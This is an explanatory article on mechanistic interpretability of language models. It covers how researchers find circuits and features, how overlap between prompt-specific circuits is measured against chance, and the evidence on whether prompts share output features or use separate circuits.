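# Shared and prompt-specific circuits in large language models

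## Features, circuits and how overlap between prompts is measured

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. Its behaviour depends on billions of numbers, called weights, that the model learns during training. Mechanistic interpretability researchers study these weights, and the numbers the network computes as it runs, to work out how a model arrives at its output. One open question is whether a model uses the same internal parts for different prompts on the same topic. For example, it may complete "The capital of Texas is" and "The capital of Ohio is" using the same parts with a few details changed, or using largely separate parts. If the parts are shared, an explanation worked out on a few prompts is more likely to apply to others. Editing a shared part will also affect every prompt that uses it.

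### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers, and circuit research mostly describes them in the terms of Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. At each token of the prompt the model keeps a running vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, which they call the residual stream. The stream starts as the token's embedding, a vector that the model looks up in a table. Each layer then reads the stream, computes something from it and adds the result back in. After any given layer the stream is therefore a plain sum:

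stream after layer *n* = embedding + everything that layers 1 to *n* have written

Because of this sum, a researcher can ask what one part contributed and what would have happened without it.

The model's components are its attention heads and MLP (multi-layer perceptron) blocks, which both write to the stream. An attention head moves information between token positions. At each position, it assigns weights to that position and every earlier one, takes the weighted average of what it reads from them, and adds a transformed copy of that average to the stream. An MLP block processes each position separately. It multiplies the stream vector by a matrix to get a longer list of numbers, called neurons, and applies a simple nonlinear function to each one. It then multiplies the result by a second matrix to get a vector of the stream's length, which it adds to the stream. *Understanding AI from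 the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes heads mainly as routing information and MLP blocks as transforming it and retrieving facts.

After the last layer, a matrix called the unembedding converts the residual stream at the final position into a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then converts the logits into probabilities. Apart from a rescaling step just before the unembedding, the path from the stream to the logits is linear, so multiplying a single component's output by the unembedding shows roughly which tokens' logits that component raises or lowers.

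### Why neurons mix meanings

The single neuron is the obvious unit for studying an MLP block, but it often works poorly because many neurons respond strongly to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, which *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) studied in small artificial networks. On this account, a model represents many more concepts than it has dimensions by giving them directions that overlap slightly, so each neuron contributes to many concepts. This works because few of those concepts occur in any one passage. Superposition remains a hypothesis for large models, and Barez and colleagues point out that neurons can come to mix meanings even in a network with enough neurons to give each concept its own.

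Researchers have therefore turned to features. A feature here is a learned direction in the model's activations that is active on few inputs and often has a describable meaning. An auxiliary network learns a set of features, called a feature dictionary. The simplest kind, a sparse autoencoder, approximates an activation vector *h* as *h* ≈ *Dz*, where the columns of *D* are the feature directions and *z* lists how strongly each feature is active. Nearly all entries of *z* are zero. A transcoder instead reads the input of an MLP block and reproduces the block's output using a few active features, each of which contributes along a fixed direction, called its decoder vector.

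Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, trained such dictionaries with up to 30 million features for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, and estimated that around a hundred features are active at any one token position. Some features, called output features, mainly raise the probability of particular next tokens. Ameisen and colleagues label these "say X" features.

### Finding a circuit

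A model can be represented as a graph whose nodes are components or features, with an edge wherever one node can read what another has written to the residual stream. To explain a behaviour, researchers look for a circuit, which is a small subgraph that accounts for it.

The standard example is *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which studied indirect object identification (IOI) in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads. In this task, the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" should end in "Mary". The task can be solved by finding the names, dropping the one that occurs twice and outputting the one that is left. On 100,000 such sentences, the model scored the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time. The paper traced this behaviour to 26 attention heads in seven classes, and the three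 main classes match the three steps. Duplicate token heads, active at the second "John", detect that the name has occurred before. S-inhibition heads (S for subject) use that signal at the end of the sentence to reduce later heads' attention to "John". Name mover heads then attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output.

Wang and colleagues tested the circuit by removing the other heads and checking whether the remaining 26 still did the task. Removing a part's contribution is called ablation. The crudest form sets the part's output to zero, but later layers may rely on its usual average, and the results are noisy. Mean ablation instead replaces the output with its average over a set of reference prompts. Wang and colleagues used sentences with three unrelated names, where nobody is the obvious recipient. This average keeps information about the sentence's grammar but removes the fact that one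 name repeats. Ablation therefore requires a decision about which information to remove.

*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes activation patching, a way to test which parts of a model affect its answer. The researcher picks two prompts that differ in one respect, runs the model on the first and stores its activations, then runs it on the second while overwriting one activation with the stored value. If the answer shifts towards that of the first prompt, the overwritten activation carries information that distinguishes the two prompts. Copying an activation from the intact ("clean") prompt into the altered ("corrupted") one tests whether it is sufficient to restore the behaviour, and copying the other way tests whether it is necessary.

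Restoring activations in a corrupted run can give a different circuit from corrupting activations in a clean run. If a component needs two inputs, restoring only one does nothing, but corrupting either one breaks the behaviour. If either input is enough, restoring one recovers the behaviour and corrupting only one has no effect. This second case occurs in GPT-2 small on the indirect object identification (IOI) task. Ablating the regular name mover heads makes them look less important than they are, because backup name movers that do little in an ordinary run then copy the name instead.

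The choice of corrupted prompt matters just as much. In IOI, changing the names but keeping the sentence pattern shows where the model represents the names. Having Mary give the drink instead of John traces what marks the indirect object, and using three different names, so that none repeats, reveals all the components relevant to the task. Heimersheim and Nanda also note that patching between "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of" finds components that treat the two people differently but misses any that work identically for both, such as those that determine that the answer is a country. This is a problem when looking for shared circuits, because contrasting two prompts cancels out the components they share.

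Patching also needs a separate run for every part under test, and GPT-2 small alone has 32,491 edges by the count in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025). Attribution methods estimate all the effects at once. The version in Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, keeps the first-order term of a Taylor expansion:

estimated effect = (corrupted activation − clean activation) · gradient of the output measure with respect to that activation

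The output measure might be the gap between the scores of "Mary" and "John". Two forward passes supply the activations, one backward pass supplies every gradient, and the edges with the largest estimated effects make up the circuit. The estimates are rough. On a small model that completes Python documentation, they correlated only weakly with the true patching effects (R² = 0.27) and were about twice as large. The method still recovered circuits found by humans better than a slower automated search did on two of three tasks. A common refinement, EAP-IG, averages the gradient over several points between the corrupted and the clean input. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) lists remaining errors, including effects that cancel out and a systematic bias from the softmax function.

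Finding a circuit involves many choices, so *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) defines a circuit relative to the method that found it. The term also covers both task circuits, which summarise many prompts, as in the IOI work, and prompt circuits, which describe a single prompt. Attribution graphs are prompt circuits that trace how features influence one another. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues call them "execution traces" as opposed to general algorithms. Studying what prompts share requires circuits for single prompts, or at least for narrow groups of them, because a task-wide average can hide the differences between prompts.

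### Four comparisons

Studies of sharing compare quite different pairs of prompts, and the literature often runs them together.

| Comparison | Example | What a model could reuse | What should differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same answer in different words | "The capital of Texas is" and "Texas has its capital in" | Most steps between reading the words and producing the answer | The handling of particular words and their positions |
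| Same relation with a different answer | Capital of Texas, capital of Ohio | The step from a state to its capital | Whatever represents Texas or Ohio, Austin or Columbus |
| Same task in another format or language | Rating a text from 1 to 5, or giving a yes-or-no verdict on it | The judgement itself | The reading of the input or the production of the output tokens |
| Different tasks | IOI and addition | General-purpose processing | Everything particular to either task |

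"The same topic" can mean any of the first three. Prompts that share only a subject, such as a question about the capital of Texas and one about the state's rainfall, count as different tasks. Comparing different tasks serves mainly as a control. If IOI and addition use the same parts, then finding those parts in two prompts about state capitals is not evidence that the parts are specific to state capitals.

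Rewording a prompt can change the circuit a little or a lot. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues, 2026) traced circuits in models that grade texts and found that paraphrasing the instructions changed the circuits little, while renaming the prompt's field labels changed them noticeably. In GPT-2 small, *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) found almost no overlap between the circuits for two sentence templates of one grammar task. IOI studies usually vary the names, and with them the answer, and often the template too, so they mix the first two comparisons unless researchers separate them.

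The expected overlap between prompts also depends on whether researchers count features or model components. Lindsey and colleagues report that, given "The state containing Dallas has its capital in", Google's Gemma 2 2B activates features for Texas and then features for saying "Austin". A prompt about Ohio would presumably need different features at both points, but the same attention heads and MLP blocks could carry them. Researchers could then correctly report near-complete overlap if they counted components and little overlap if they counted features.

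### Jaccard overlap and its chance level

The usual score is the Jaccard overlap, the number of items two sets share divided by the number in at least one of them. It runs from 0 to 1 and is usually lower than the fraction of a circuit that is shared, which is the figure most readers have in mind. Two circuits of equal size that share half their units score 0.33, and they must share two thirds to score 0.5. If the circuits differ in size, the score cannot reach 1. For example, a circuit of 100 edges that lies entirely within one of 400 scores 0.25.

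Two sets of units chosen at random also overlap. If each set holds a fraction *p* of all units, a given unit is in both with probability *p*² and in at least one with probability 2*p* − *p*². Dividing the first by the second gives an expected overlap of about *p*/(2 − *p*). This is 0.053 for sets the size of the top 10% of units, 0.026 for the top 5%, 0.010 for the top 2% and 0.005 for the top 1%.

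Two sets of results look different when compared with chance. *Decodable But Not Detachable* (2026) compared the top 2% of neurons for different languages and school subjects in three models. The highest overlap was 0.0029 between languages and 0.0162 between subjects, and the paper describes both as near zero. The chance level is 0.010, so the language sets overlap less than random sets would, while the closest pair of subjects, biomedicine and elementary science, overlaps somewhat more. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) compared circuits made of the top 5% of edges for variants of one task and found mean overlaps between 0.30 and 0.66. The paper calls this a moderate fraction at most, although it is 12 to 25 times the chance level.

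Chance affects overlap scores more when the sets are small. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) compares sets of ten attention heads and takes its chance baseline from the hypergeometric distribution, which gives the exact probability of each possible number of shared heads. For sets of ten drawn from the 144 heads in GPT-2 small, the expected overlap score is 0.038. But about one in seven pairs of random sets shares two or more heads and so scores at least 0.11, which makes a single score of that size weak evidence that the overlap is not due to chance.

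The formula is also valid only if every unit is equally likely to be selected, which is seldom true. In one experiment, *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* extracted 330 circuits from GPT-2 small under varying settings, and only 464 of the 32,491 edges appeared in any of them. The expected overlap between two random sets of 100 edges is 0.0015 if they are drawn from all the edges and 0.12 if they are drawn from those 464.

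The overlap expected by chance also depends on the types of components in each circuit. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) took the top 10% of components in several models (about 23 of 234 in Gemma 2 2B). In the Gemma 2 models, more than 90% of the components in the resulting task circuits were MLP blocks, and Gemma 2 2B has only 26 of those. Two sets that each contain 21 MLP blocks and two heads, picked at random within each type, would overlap by about 0.59, whereas the plain formula, which ignores type, gives 0.053. A fair baseline therefore has to match the mix of component types as well as the number of components.

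Features have the opposite problem, because chance overlap is practically zero when only a hundred are active out of millions. Any feature that is active on most English text will push the overlap between two prompts above chance, even if the prompts are unrelated. An unrelated prompt is therefore a better baseline than a random set of features.

An overlap score can depend as much on the unit of comparison and the method used to find the circuits as on the prompts. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, compared circuits from two versions of a small transformer trained on formal proofs. The circuits overlapped heavily when compared by attention heads, provided a fixed rule broke ties between heads with equal scores. Breaking ties at random sharply reduced the overlap. The same circuits overlapped little when compared by groups of connections,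 sometimes hardly more than chance. Li and Subramani found that two attribution methods applied to the same tasks produced component circuits that overlapped by only 0.23 on average, while circuits for different tasks overlapped by 0.56 under one of those methods. Scores from different methods therefore cannot be compared directly.

An overlap of 1 is not a realistic ceiling either, because repeating the same extraction on fresh examples usually selects somewhat different units. Feldhus and colleagues account for this by splitting their data in half and comparing the circuits from each half. The circuits for their paraphrased prompts overlapped with those for the originals about as much as the two halves' circuits overlapped with each other, which is the most sharing the method could have detected. When comparing several circuits at once, some papers report the units common to all of them.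 *Query Circuits* (2025) found 66 edges common to a set of 500-edge circuits, most of which were for paraphrases of a single query. If a random edge has an independent probability *p* of being in each circuit, its probability of being in all *k* circuits is *p* to the power *k*. The number of shared edges expected by chance therefore falls quickly as more circuits are compared, and so does the number observed.

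Researchers have drawn four different conclusions from measurements of this kind. Work with attribution graphs suggests that prompts share output features but reach them by different routes earlier in the computation. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) concludes from IOI that one task has several circuits, each used by a family of prompts. Makou and colleagues argue that circuits that look different can carry out the same mechanism, and that the differences arise largely from the search for them. Li and Subramani find that the components prompts share serve every task, related or not.

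## The view that prompts share output features and reach them by different routes

Two prompts can lead a model to the same next word for different reasons. One might ask for the capital of Texas and another for the home of a particular music festival, and both could end in "Austin". On this view, the model produces the word through the same output features in both cases, but different upstream features activate those output features. This fits how features work, because an output feature responds to whatever earlier parts of the model have written in one direction, regardless of which parts wrote it. Most of the evidence comes from attribution graphs, which researchers usually build with transcoders.

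### What a transcoder feature reads and writes

Besides the decoder vector along which it writes, each transcoder feature has an encoder vector, which determines when the feature is active. If *x* is the residual stream that enters the MLP block, then:

activation = encoder · *x* if this exceeds a threshold, and 0 otherwise

transcoder output = sum over all features of (activation × decoder)

The dot stands for the dot product, which multiplies two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results. Training adjusts the vectors so that the output is close to the MLP block's while few features are active. After training, both vectors are the same for every prompt, and only the activation varies. A second training run would give a partly different set of features, so the vectors are fixed only within one dictionary.

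Ameisen and colleagues used cross-layer transcoders, in which each feature reads the residual stream at one layer but writes to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones, with a separate decoder vector for each. This shortens the paths between features. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", ordinary transcoders gave a chain of seven Copenhagen features, whereas the cross-layer version had Copenhagen features only in layer 1. The length of a route therefore depends partly on the type of transcoder, and the shorter path, though easier to read, may omit steps that the model takes.

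### Building an attribution graph

To build a graph for one prompt, Ameisen and colleagues replace the model's MLP blocks with the transcoder. With their largest dictionary for an 18-layer test model, the modified model's most likely next token matched the original's on only about half of the test prompts. They therefore add an error term at each layer and token position, equal to the difference between the block's real output and the transcoder's. They also freeze the attention patterns (the weights that each head gives to earlier tokens) and the model's rescaling steps at their values from an ordinary run. The resulting "local replacement model" gives exactly the same output as the original. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) notes that this is true only for the given input, because the error terms are specific to it.

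With these quantities frozen, the input to each feature is a sum of contributions from earlier in the model. The graph's nodes are the active features, the embeddings of the prompt's tokens, the error terms and the most likely output tokens. The weight of an edge is the amount that one node contributes to another.

Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges, so an algorithm keeps only the nodes and edges that most influence the output. The default settings remove about 90% of the nodes and lose about 20% of the explained behaviour. Researchers then sort the remaining features by hand into groups with similar roles, called supernodes.

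### The weight of an edge

The direct edge between two features at the same token position is:

edge = source activation × (source decoder · target encoder)

The dot product in brackets is the same for every prompt. *Transcoder-based Circuit Analysis for Interpretable Single-Cell Foundation Models* (2025), which applies the method to models of cell biology, treats it as a general connection between the two features, scaled by the source's activation on a particular input. In a cross-layer transcoder, the source decoder in this formula is the sum of the vectors that the source writes before the target's layer. Features can also influence one another through attention heads, and that part of the edge depends on the prompt's frozen attention patterns as well as the source's activation.

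A similar formula gives a feature's direct effect on the score of a possible next token:

effect on a token's logit = activation × (decoder · unembedding vector of that token)

This ignores the final rescaling step, which, when frozen, multiplies the result by a constant. An output feature is one whose decoder has a large dot product with the unembedding vectors of one token or a few related tokens.

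An invented example with a three-number residual stream shows how different features can have the same effect on an output feature. Suppose the output feature has the encoder (1, 0, 0), so it responds only to the first number. Prompt 1 activates feature A, which has the decoder (0.9, 0.1, 0) and an activation of 2. Its edge to the output feature is 2 × 0.9 = 1.8. Prompt 2 activates feature B, which has the decoder (0.6, 0, 0.8) and an activation of 3. Its edge is 3 × 0.6 = 1.8. The output feature receives the same input from both prompts, so it responds the same way.

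These two prompts have a Jaccard overlap of 1 among output features and 0 among upstream features. Their overlap across all features is 1/3, since they share one feature out of three. If each prompt had activated five upstream features of its own instead of one, the overall overlap would be 1/11, even though they would still share the output feature. A low overall overlap is therefore compatible with the view.

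However, A and B are not interchangeable, because A adds (1.8, 0.2, 0) to the stream and B adds (1.8, 0, 2.4). A token with the unembedding vector (0, 0, 1) would gain 2.4 from B and nothing from A. The model could then give different probabilities on the two prompts even though the output feature behaves identically.

### Why the ends of two routes look alike

Activity near the output can look similar across prompts because the model reuses the same feature, as in the example, or because different features write in similar directions. Ameisen and colleagues give a real case in which Claude 3.5 Haiku's smaller 18-layer counterpart is prompted for the acronym of a fictional "National Digital Analytics Group". Three features are active on the word "Digital", each responding to the word in different cases and contexts, and all three feed the same later features. Two prompts that activated different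 features from this group would share no feature at that point, although the features would do the same job. Attention heads can duplicate one another's output in the same way.

The unembedding is another source of similarity. Each token has one unembedding vector, and anything that directly raises the score of "Austin" must write along that token's vector. When the model answers "Austin" to two prompts, its late layers will therefore tend to write in a common direction, even if the two prompts share no features or heads. Finding that direction on both prompts is evidence only that both lead to "Austin".

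Prompts with the same answer may not share an output feature, either. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" but found no feature that was active on all of them. Features also became more specific as the dictionary grew. The model may separately represent different reasons for saying "during", or a large dictionary may split one direction into many features.

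This result rules out the simplest form of the view, in which one "say X" feature serves every prompt that ends in X. A weaker form, in which prompts share a group of related output features, could still be true. But it is harder to test, because researchers usually form such groups by hand for each graph, and different features in a group may be active on different prompts.

### Other meanings of "decoder"

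The decoder vectors above belong to a feature dictionary. "Decoder" has a different meaning in "decoder-only", which describes the architecture of models such as GPT-2, Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1. In these models, each token position uses information only from itself and earlier positions, and the model generates text one token at a time. These models have no dictionary vectors of their own. The closest counterparts in their weights are the input and output weights of each MLP neuron, which are also the same for every prompt.

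In a third sense, "decoding" means generating text one token at a time, after the model has processed the whole prompt in a stage called prefill. In *DECODESHARE*, Shao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recorded the model's internal state during decoding on a range of tasks, found the directions along which it varied most, and kept those that accounted for at least 0.1% of the variation in every task. Removing these directions during decoding lowered average accuracy on seven question-answering tasks by 19.5 percentage points. Removing the same number of directions estimated from prefill, or chosen at random, changed it by less than half a point.

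The result resembles the view that prompts share the last part of their computation, but most of what the tasks shared was not directions for producing particular tokens. In Llama 2 7B, Shao and colleagues split 32 shared directions into three that mainly read out tokens and 29 others. Removing the three left accuracy almost unchanged, while removing the 29 lowered it by 16.8 points. When they took answers that the removal had made wrong and restored the shared component from a different example, this corrected the answers about as often as restoring the original component did, so the component did not carry the particular answer. The component seems to be general machinery for answering questions, and the result leaves open whether two prompts on the same topic share output features.

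### The capital of the state containing Dallas

The best-known attribution graph comes from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), which studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes the prompt "the capital of the state containing Dallas is". A model could answer from a stored association between Dallas and Austin, or it could work out the state first and then the capital. In the graph, features for Dallas lead to features for Texas, which the prompt never mentions, and these lead to "Austin". *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes very similar circuitry in Llama 3.1 8B. Its method traces the model's own MLP neurons instead of transcoder features, so its evidence for the intermediate step does not depend on a learned dictionary. The neuron groups for this task include "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin".

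A single prompt can also use more than one route. In Gemma 2 2B, Lindsey and colleagues found shortcut paths from Dallas directly to Austin alongside the path through Texas. Ameisen and colleagues found parallel paths on a prompt about the sport Michael Jordan plays. The words "plays" and "sport" led to features that promoted sports in general, while the name led to features for basketball. Suppressing either group greatly lowered the score of "basketball" but had a smaller effect on the other group. Two prompts may therefore differ in how much they rely on each route, and a list of active features would not show this.

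The step through the state also recurs across prompts. Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, used a language model to sort the features in Gemma 2 2B's graphs for 100 such questions, half with a US state as the intermediate step and half with a country. They found a group of features for the intermediate place in 97 of the graphs. Two of the other three also contained such features, but the sorting had missed them. Setting the group's activations to zero lowered the probability of the correct answer and doubling them raised it, even on questions the model had initially answered wrongly.

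Given these results, "different routes" could mean different features or different steps. The model uses different features for the city, state and capital in a prompt about Dallas than in one about Oakland, but it goes from city to state to capital in both, so in that sense the route is the same. If it answered a prompt mainly through the direct association between city and capital, the steps would differ too. Feature overlap could be low in both comparisons, so low overlap alone does not show whether the steps differ.

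### Swapping one state for another

The role of a feature is often unclear from a single prompt. In *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, Birardi and Paulo (2026) give the example of a Gemma 2 2B feature that is most active on the word "is" in the Dallas prompt. It could be a feature for the word itself. But on other prompts it is also active on "as" and "the", and in all these cases the word "capital" follows. Birardi and Paulo therefore ran each feature in a graph on four or five related prompts and used fixed rules to assign it one of four roles.

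| Role | Where the feature is active across prompts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic-dictionary | On the same content word nearly every time | A feature for "iPhone" |
| Semantic-concept | On several related content words | A feature for the painter Edward Hopper, also active on "painting" |
| Relationship | Across much of the text, with no clear peak | A feature active throughout sentences about states and capitals |
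| Say-X | On words such as "is" or "the" shortly before X, from layer 7 onwards | The feature for saying "capital" |

The rules assign these labels based on where features are active, without using the formula for effects on tokens. A feature that is regularly active just before "Austin" is labeled "Say (Austin)" even if its decoder vector does not point towards that token. For the Dallas prompt, the rules sorted 458 of 1,182 features into eight groups.

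Birardi and Paulo then tested the groups by swapping them between prompts. In one case, they gave the model a prompt about the state containing Fort Wayne (Indiana). They suppressed the features that stood for Indiana and its capital, amplified those that the Minnesota prompt had used, and checked whether the model named Saint Paul instead of Indianapolis. They ran every ordered pair of the 50 states and repeated the experiment with three other kinds of question. Each prompt had one group for the input, one for the intermediate step and one for the answer (the city, the state and the capital in the state prompts), which gives seven combinations to swap.

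| Question | Pairs | All three groups, default strength | Best combination, tuned strength | Random features, tuned strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of the state containing a city | 2,450 | 31.4% | 72.8% | 0.7% |
| Author of the book with a character | 90 | 6.7% | 77.8% | 0.0% |
| Founder of the company behind a product | 132 | 23.5% | 41.7% | 7.6% |
| First name of a painting's artist | 90 | 4.4% | 18.9% | 1.1% |

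The 72.8% figure counts a pair as redirected if any of the seven combinations worked after a search for a suitable strength. The best single combination, state and capital together, redirected 43.6% of pairs at the default strength. The random sets had the same number of features per layer as the labelled ones, and each pair had three random draws. The random features were at some disadvantage because they had fewer attempts, but this can hardly explain a gap of 72 points. At the default strength, the paper's tables list two rates for random features on the state question, 0.2% and 4.6%, both far below 31.4%. The features with the most influence in the graph, chosen regardless of their labels, redirected only 4.2% of state pairs even after tuning.

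Some failures show how specific the amplified features have to be. When Birardi and Paulo tried to replace Vermont with Kansas, the model named Hutchinson, a Kansas city that is not the capital. When they replaced Windows with Oculus by swapping only the company features, the model named the Rift, an Oculus product, instead of the founder. Paintings were harder still, because the answer was a first name such as "Claude" or "Pablo", which has many associations outside art.

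A successful swap shows that later parts of the model respond to features taken from another prompt, so the parts that produce a capital are not tied to the state in the original question. But a swap can succeed without a shared route, because amplified capital features can directly make the answer token more likely. Swapping only the state features is a better test, since later parts of the model must still connect Minnesota to Saint Paul. This worked for 24.1% of pairs. Swapping only the city features, which would require the model to repeat both steps, worked for 8.3%. The low rate is weak evidence against a shared route, because the default setting multiplies activations by 20 and sometimes makes the model produce nonsense.

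All the swaps for each kind of question used the same sentence template, so they do not test whether rewording a prompt changes the route, although Birardi and Paulo separately compared feature overlap across phrasings and entities. The disappearance of the original answer is not informative either, because almost any large enough disturbance can cause it. At the default strength, random features suppressed the original capital on 83.4% of state pairs, compared with 92.8% for the labelled features.

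### What frozen attention leaves out

Attribution graphs hold attention fixed, which is a serious problem for claims about routes. They show that information moved from one token to another, but not why a head attended to the earlier token. Ameisen and colleagues give the example "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which Claude 3.5 Haiku continues with "Sally". The graph has edges from the earlier "Sally" to features for saying it, but doesn't show how the model found the name. In simple models that do this kind of copying, heads attend to "Sally" because it came after an earlier "Aunt".

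On a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph traced the answer "B" to features for text following "(B)", but did not show how the model recognised 1945 as the right year. Ameisen and colleagues had to search by hand to find three features that were active on correct answers. Interventions showed that these features were important.

An edge also sums the contributions of every head that carries information between two positions, so two prompts can have identical edges while using different heads. In the indirect object identification task, for example, the S-inhibition heads in GPT-2 small change where the name mover heads attend, and a graph with frozen attention patterns leaves out that influence. Graphs for two sentences might both show "Mary" leading to features for saying "Mary", even if the model ruled out "John" in different ways. Graphs also normally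 omit inactive features, so they can miss a route that works by keeping a feature inactive.

Birardi and Paulo let attention vary during their swaps, so the successful swaps do not depend on frozen attention patterns. However, they used graphs with frozen attention to choose which features to swap. Arora and colleagues compare each neuron's role across many prompts, so they rely less on any single example, but their method also leaves out influence on where heads attend.

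Later work has begun to trace attention itself. A head gives a high score to an earlier token when information at the current position (the query) matches information at that token (the key). If features make up the information on both sides, the score is also a sum:

attention score = sum over feature pairs of (query feature activation × key feature activation × the head's weight for the pair)

*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) explained attention patterns through such interactions and added the results to attribution graphs. Anthropic researchers applied the same kind of sum to a single head in a 2026 article on the Transformer Circuits Thread, the company's site for interpretability research. The head links the word "gleam" at the end of a line of verse to the line break after "dream". The match involved a feature for an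 "-ea" sound at the end of a line, whereas a head that copied exact words would match a feature for the current word with a feature for whatever had followed that word earlier. Applied to two prompts with the same output features, the method could show whether a head attended to the same kind of token for the same reason, but the number of feature pairs makes it much harder to use than an ordinary graph.

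Another approach changes the model so that there is less attention to explain. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) trained GPT-2 further to remove most of its attention connections, then examined ten attribution graphs. On average, accounting for 90% of an edge's influence took 3.4 times fewer heads and 16.1 times fewer pairs of token positions in the sparse model than in the original. In one example, 80% of the influence passed through five heads in the sparse model and more than forty in the original, so a single edge in an ordinary graph can hide a lot of routing. The sparse model's routes are easier to read, but the extra training may have changed them.

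### Weights that hold across prompts

The other half of the objection is that each graph describes one prompt. The edge formula may offer a way around this. The dot product between one feature's decoder and another's encoder is the same for all prompts, and Ameisen and colleagues call it a virtual weight. In principle, listing all the virtual weights into an output feature would give every direct route to it, including those a particular prompt does not use.

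In practice many of these weights are meaningless. Millions of features share one residual stream, so two features that are never active together can have a large virtual weight between them by accident. Ameisen and colleagues call this interference. When they listed the strongest connections of a feature for saying the name of a game, many of the connected features had no clear relation to games. They then scaled each weight by how often and how strongly the two features were active together:

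adjusted weight = virtual weight × (average of source activation × target activation) ÷ (average target activation)

Many more of the top connections then made sense. But some connections with tiny virtual weights became strong, so the result depended heavily on which features were active together in the data. *Circuit Insights* (2025) makes the same criticism and concludes that the adjustment has limited use as a method based on weights alone. The adjustment also handles inhibition poorly and leaves out connections through attention. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) studies individual weights without first choosing a behaviour to explain, so its method can describe weights that belong to no known circuit, but only in models with sparse weights.

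Restricting the analysis to one narrow subject worked better. Ameisen and colleagues ran 10,000 addition prompts covering every pair of numbers from 0 to 99 and kept only the features that were active on at least ten of them. Most of the remaining virtual weights were interpretable. Features for saying a number that ends in 5 received input from several features, including one for adding numbers that end in 6 and 9 and another for numbers that end in 7 and 8. This is the clearest evidence for the view, because the weights connect several upstream features to the same output features, and the numbers in the prompt determine which upstream features are active.

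This pattern is expected because a feature is active when a weighted sum of its inputs passes a threshold. Suppose one feature read the final digits of both numbers directly and was active on both 6 + 9 and 7 + 8. Its weighted sums for these two problems add up to the same total as those for 6 + 8 and 7 + 9, since the same four digits appear in the same positions. If both sums in the first pair pass the threshold, at least one in the second pair must too, so the feature would also be active on a problem whose answer ends in 4 or 6. A feature for answers ending in 5 therefore needs an intermediate step, which features for particular pairs of digits supply.

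The argument applies to dictionary features, and the model itself may add differently. Lindsey and colleagues point to separate evidence that models represent numbers along a helix and add them using trigonometric operations. Attribution graphs of addition do not recover this structure and instead show features for particular inputs. Transcoder training rewards preserving information but not its geometry, so it can break a continuous structure into many separate features. If that has happened here, the features for 6 + 9 and 7 + 8 are parts of one computation that the model uses for both sums.

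## The view that one task has several circuits, each used by a family of prompts

Work that traces attention directly, instead of freezing it, suggests that a model can pick out a word for different reasons even in nearly identical sentences. On this view, the prompts for a task such as indirect object identification (IOI) fall into families, each with its own circuit, although these circuits may share many parts.

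Gabriel Franco and colleagues at Boston University make the fullest case for this view in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, released in February 2026 and later revised. They traced a separate circuit for each of 3,000 IOI prompts, then compared the circuits to see which were similar.

### How ACC++ traces a circuit

Their method, ACC++, refines an earlier one called attention-causal communication (ACC). It starts with a head that attends strongly from one token to another and identifies what earlier parts of the model wrote to cause this. The head's score for the two tokens depends on the residual stream at both positions and on a fixed matrix of weights, called the query-key matrix:

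attention score = *x* · Ω · *y*

Here *x* is the stream at the attending token, *y* is the stream at the other token and Ω is the matrix. A standard operation called singular value decomposition splits Ω into pairs of directions. Each pair has a direction *u* for the attending token, a direction *v* for the other token and a strength σ, so the score becomes a sum:

attention score = sum over pairs of (*x* · *u*) × σ × (*v* · *y*)

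Each pair raises the score if earlier components have written along *u* at one token and along *v* at the other, with matching signs. A head in GPT-2 small has 64 of these pairs, which are the same for every prompt.

Because the residual stream is also a sum, ACC++ can split the score further. A candidate signal is the output of one earlier component along one direction. A head in GPT-2's tenth layer comes after 108 other heads, nine MLP blocks and the embedding. These 118 components and 64 directions give 118 × 64 = 7,552 candidates at a single token.

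ACC++ then credits each candidate with a share of the attention weight. Like EAP-IG, it uses integrated gradients, but it averages the gradients over scores from zero to the actual score. Because softmax normalizes scores across tokens, a signal gets credit only for raising the chosen token's score relative to the others, and a signal that raises every token's score equally gets none.

Next, the method removes candidates in order of credit until the attention weight falls below a threshold, and the removed candidates enter the circuit. The threshold is 2.5 divided by the number of tokens the head can attend to, which is 2.5 times the weight each token would get if the head spread its attention evenly. Franco and colleagues chose 2.5 because the distribution of attention weights bends at about that point in all three models they studied.

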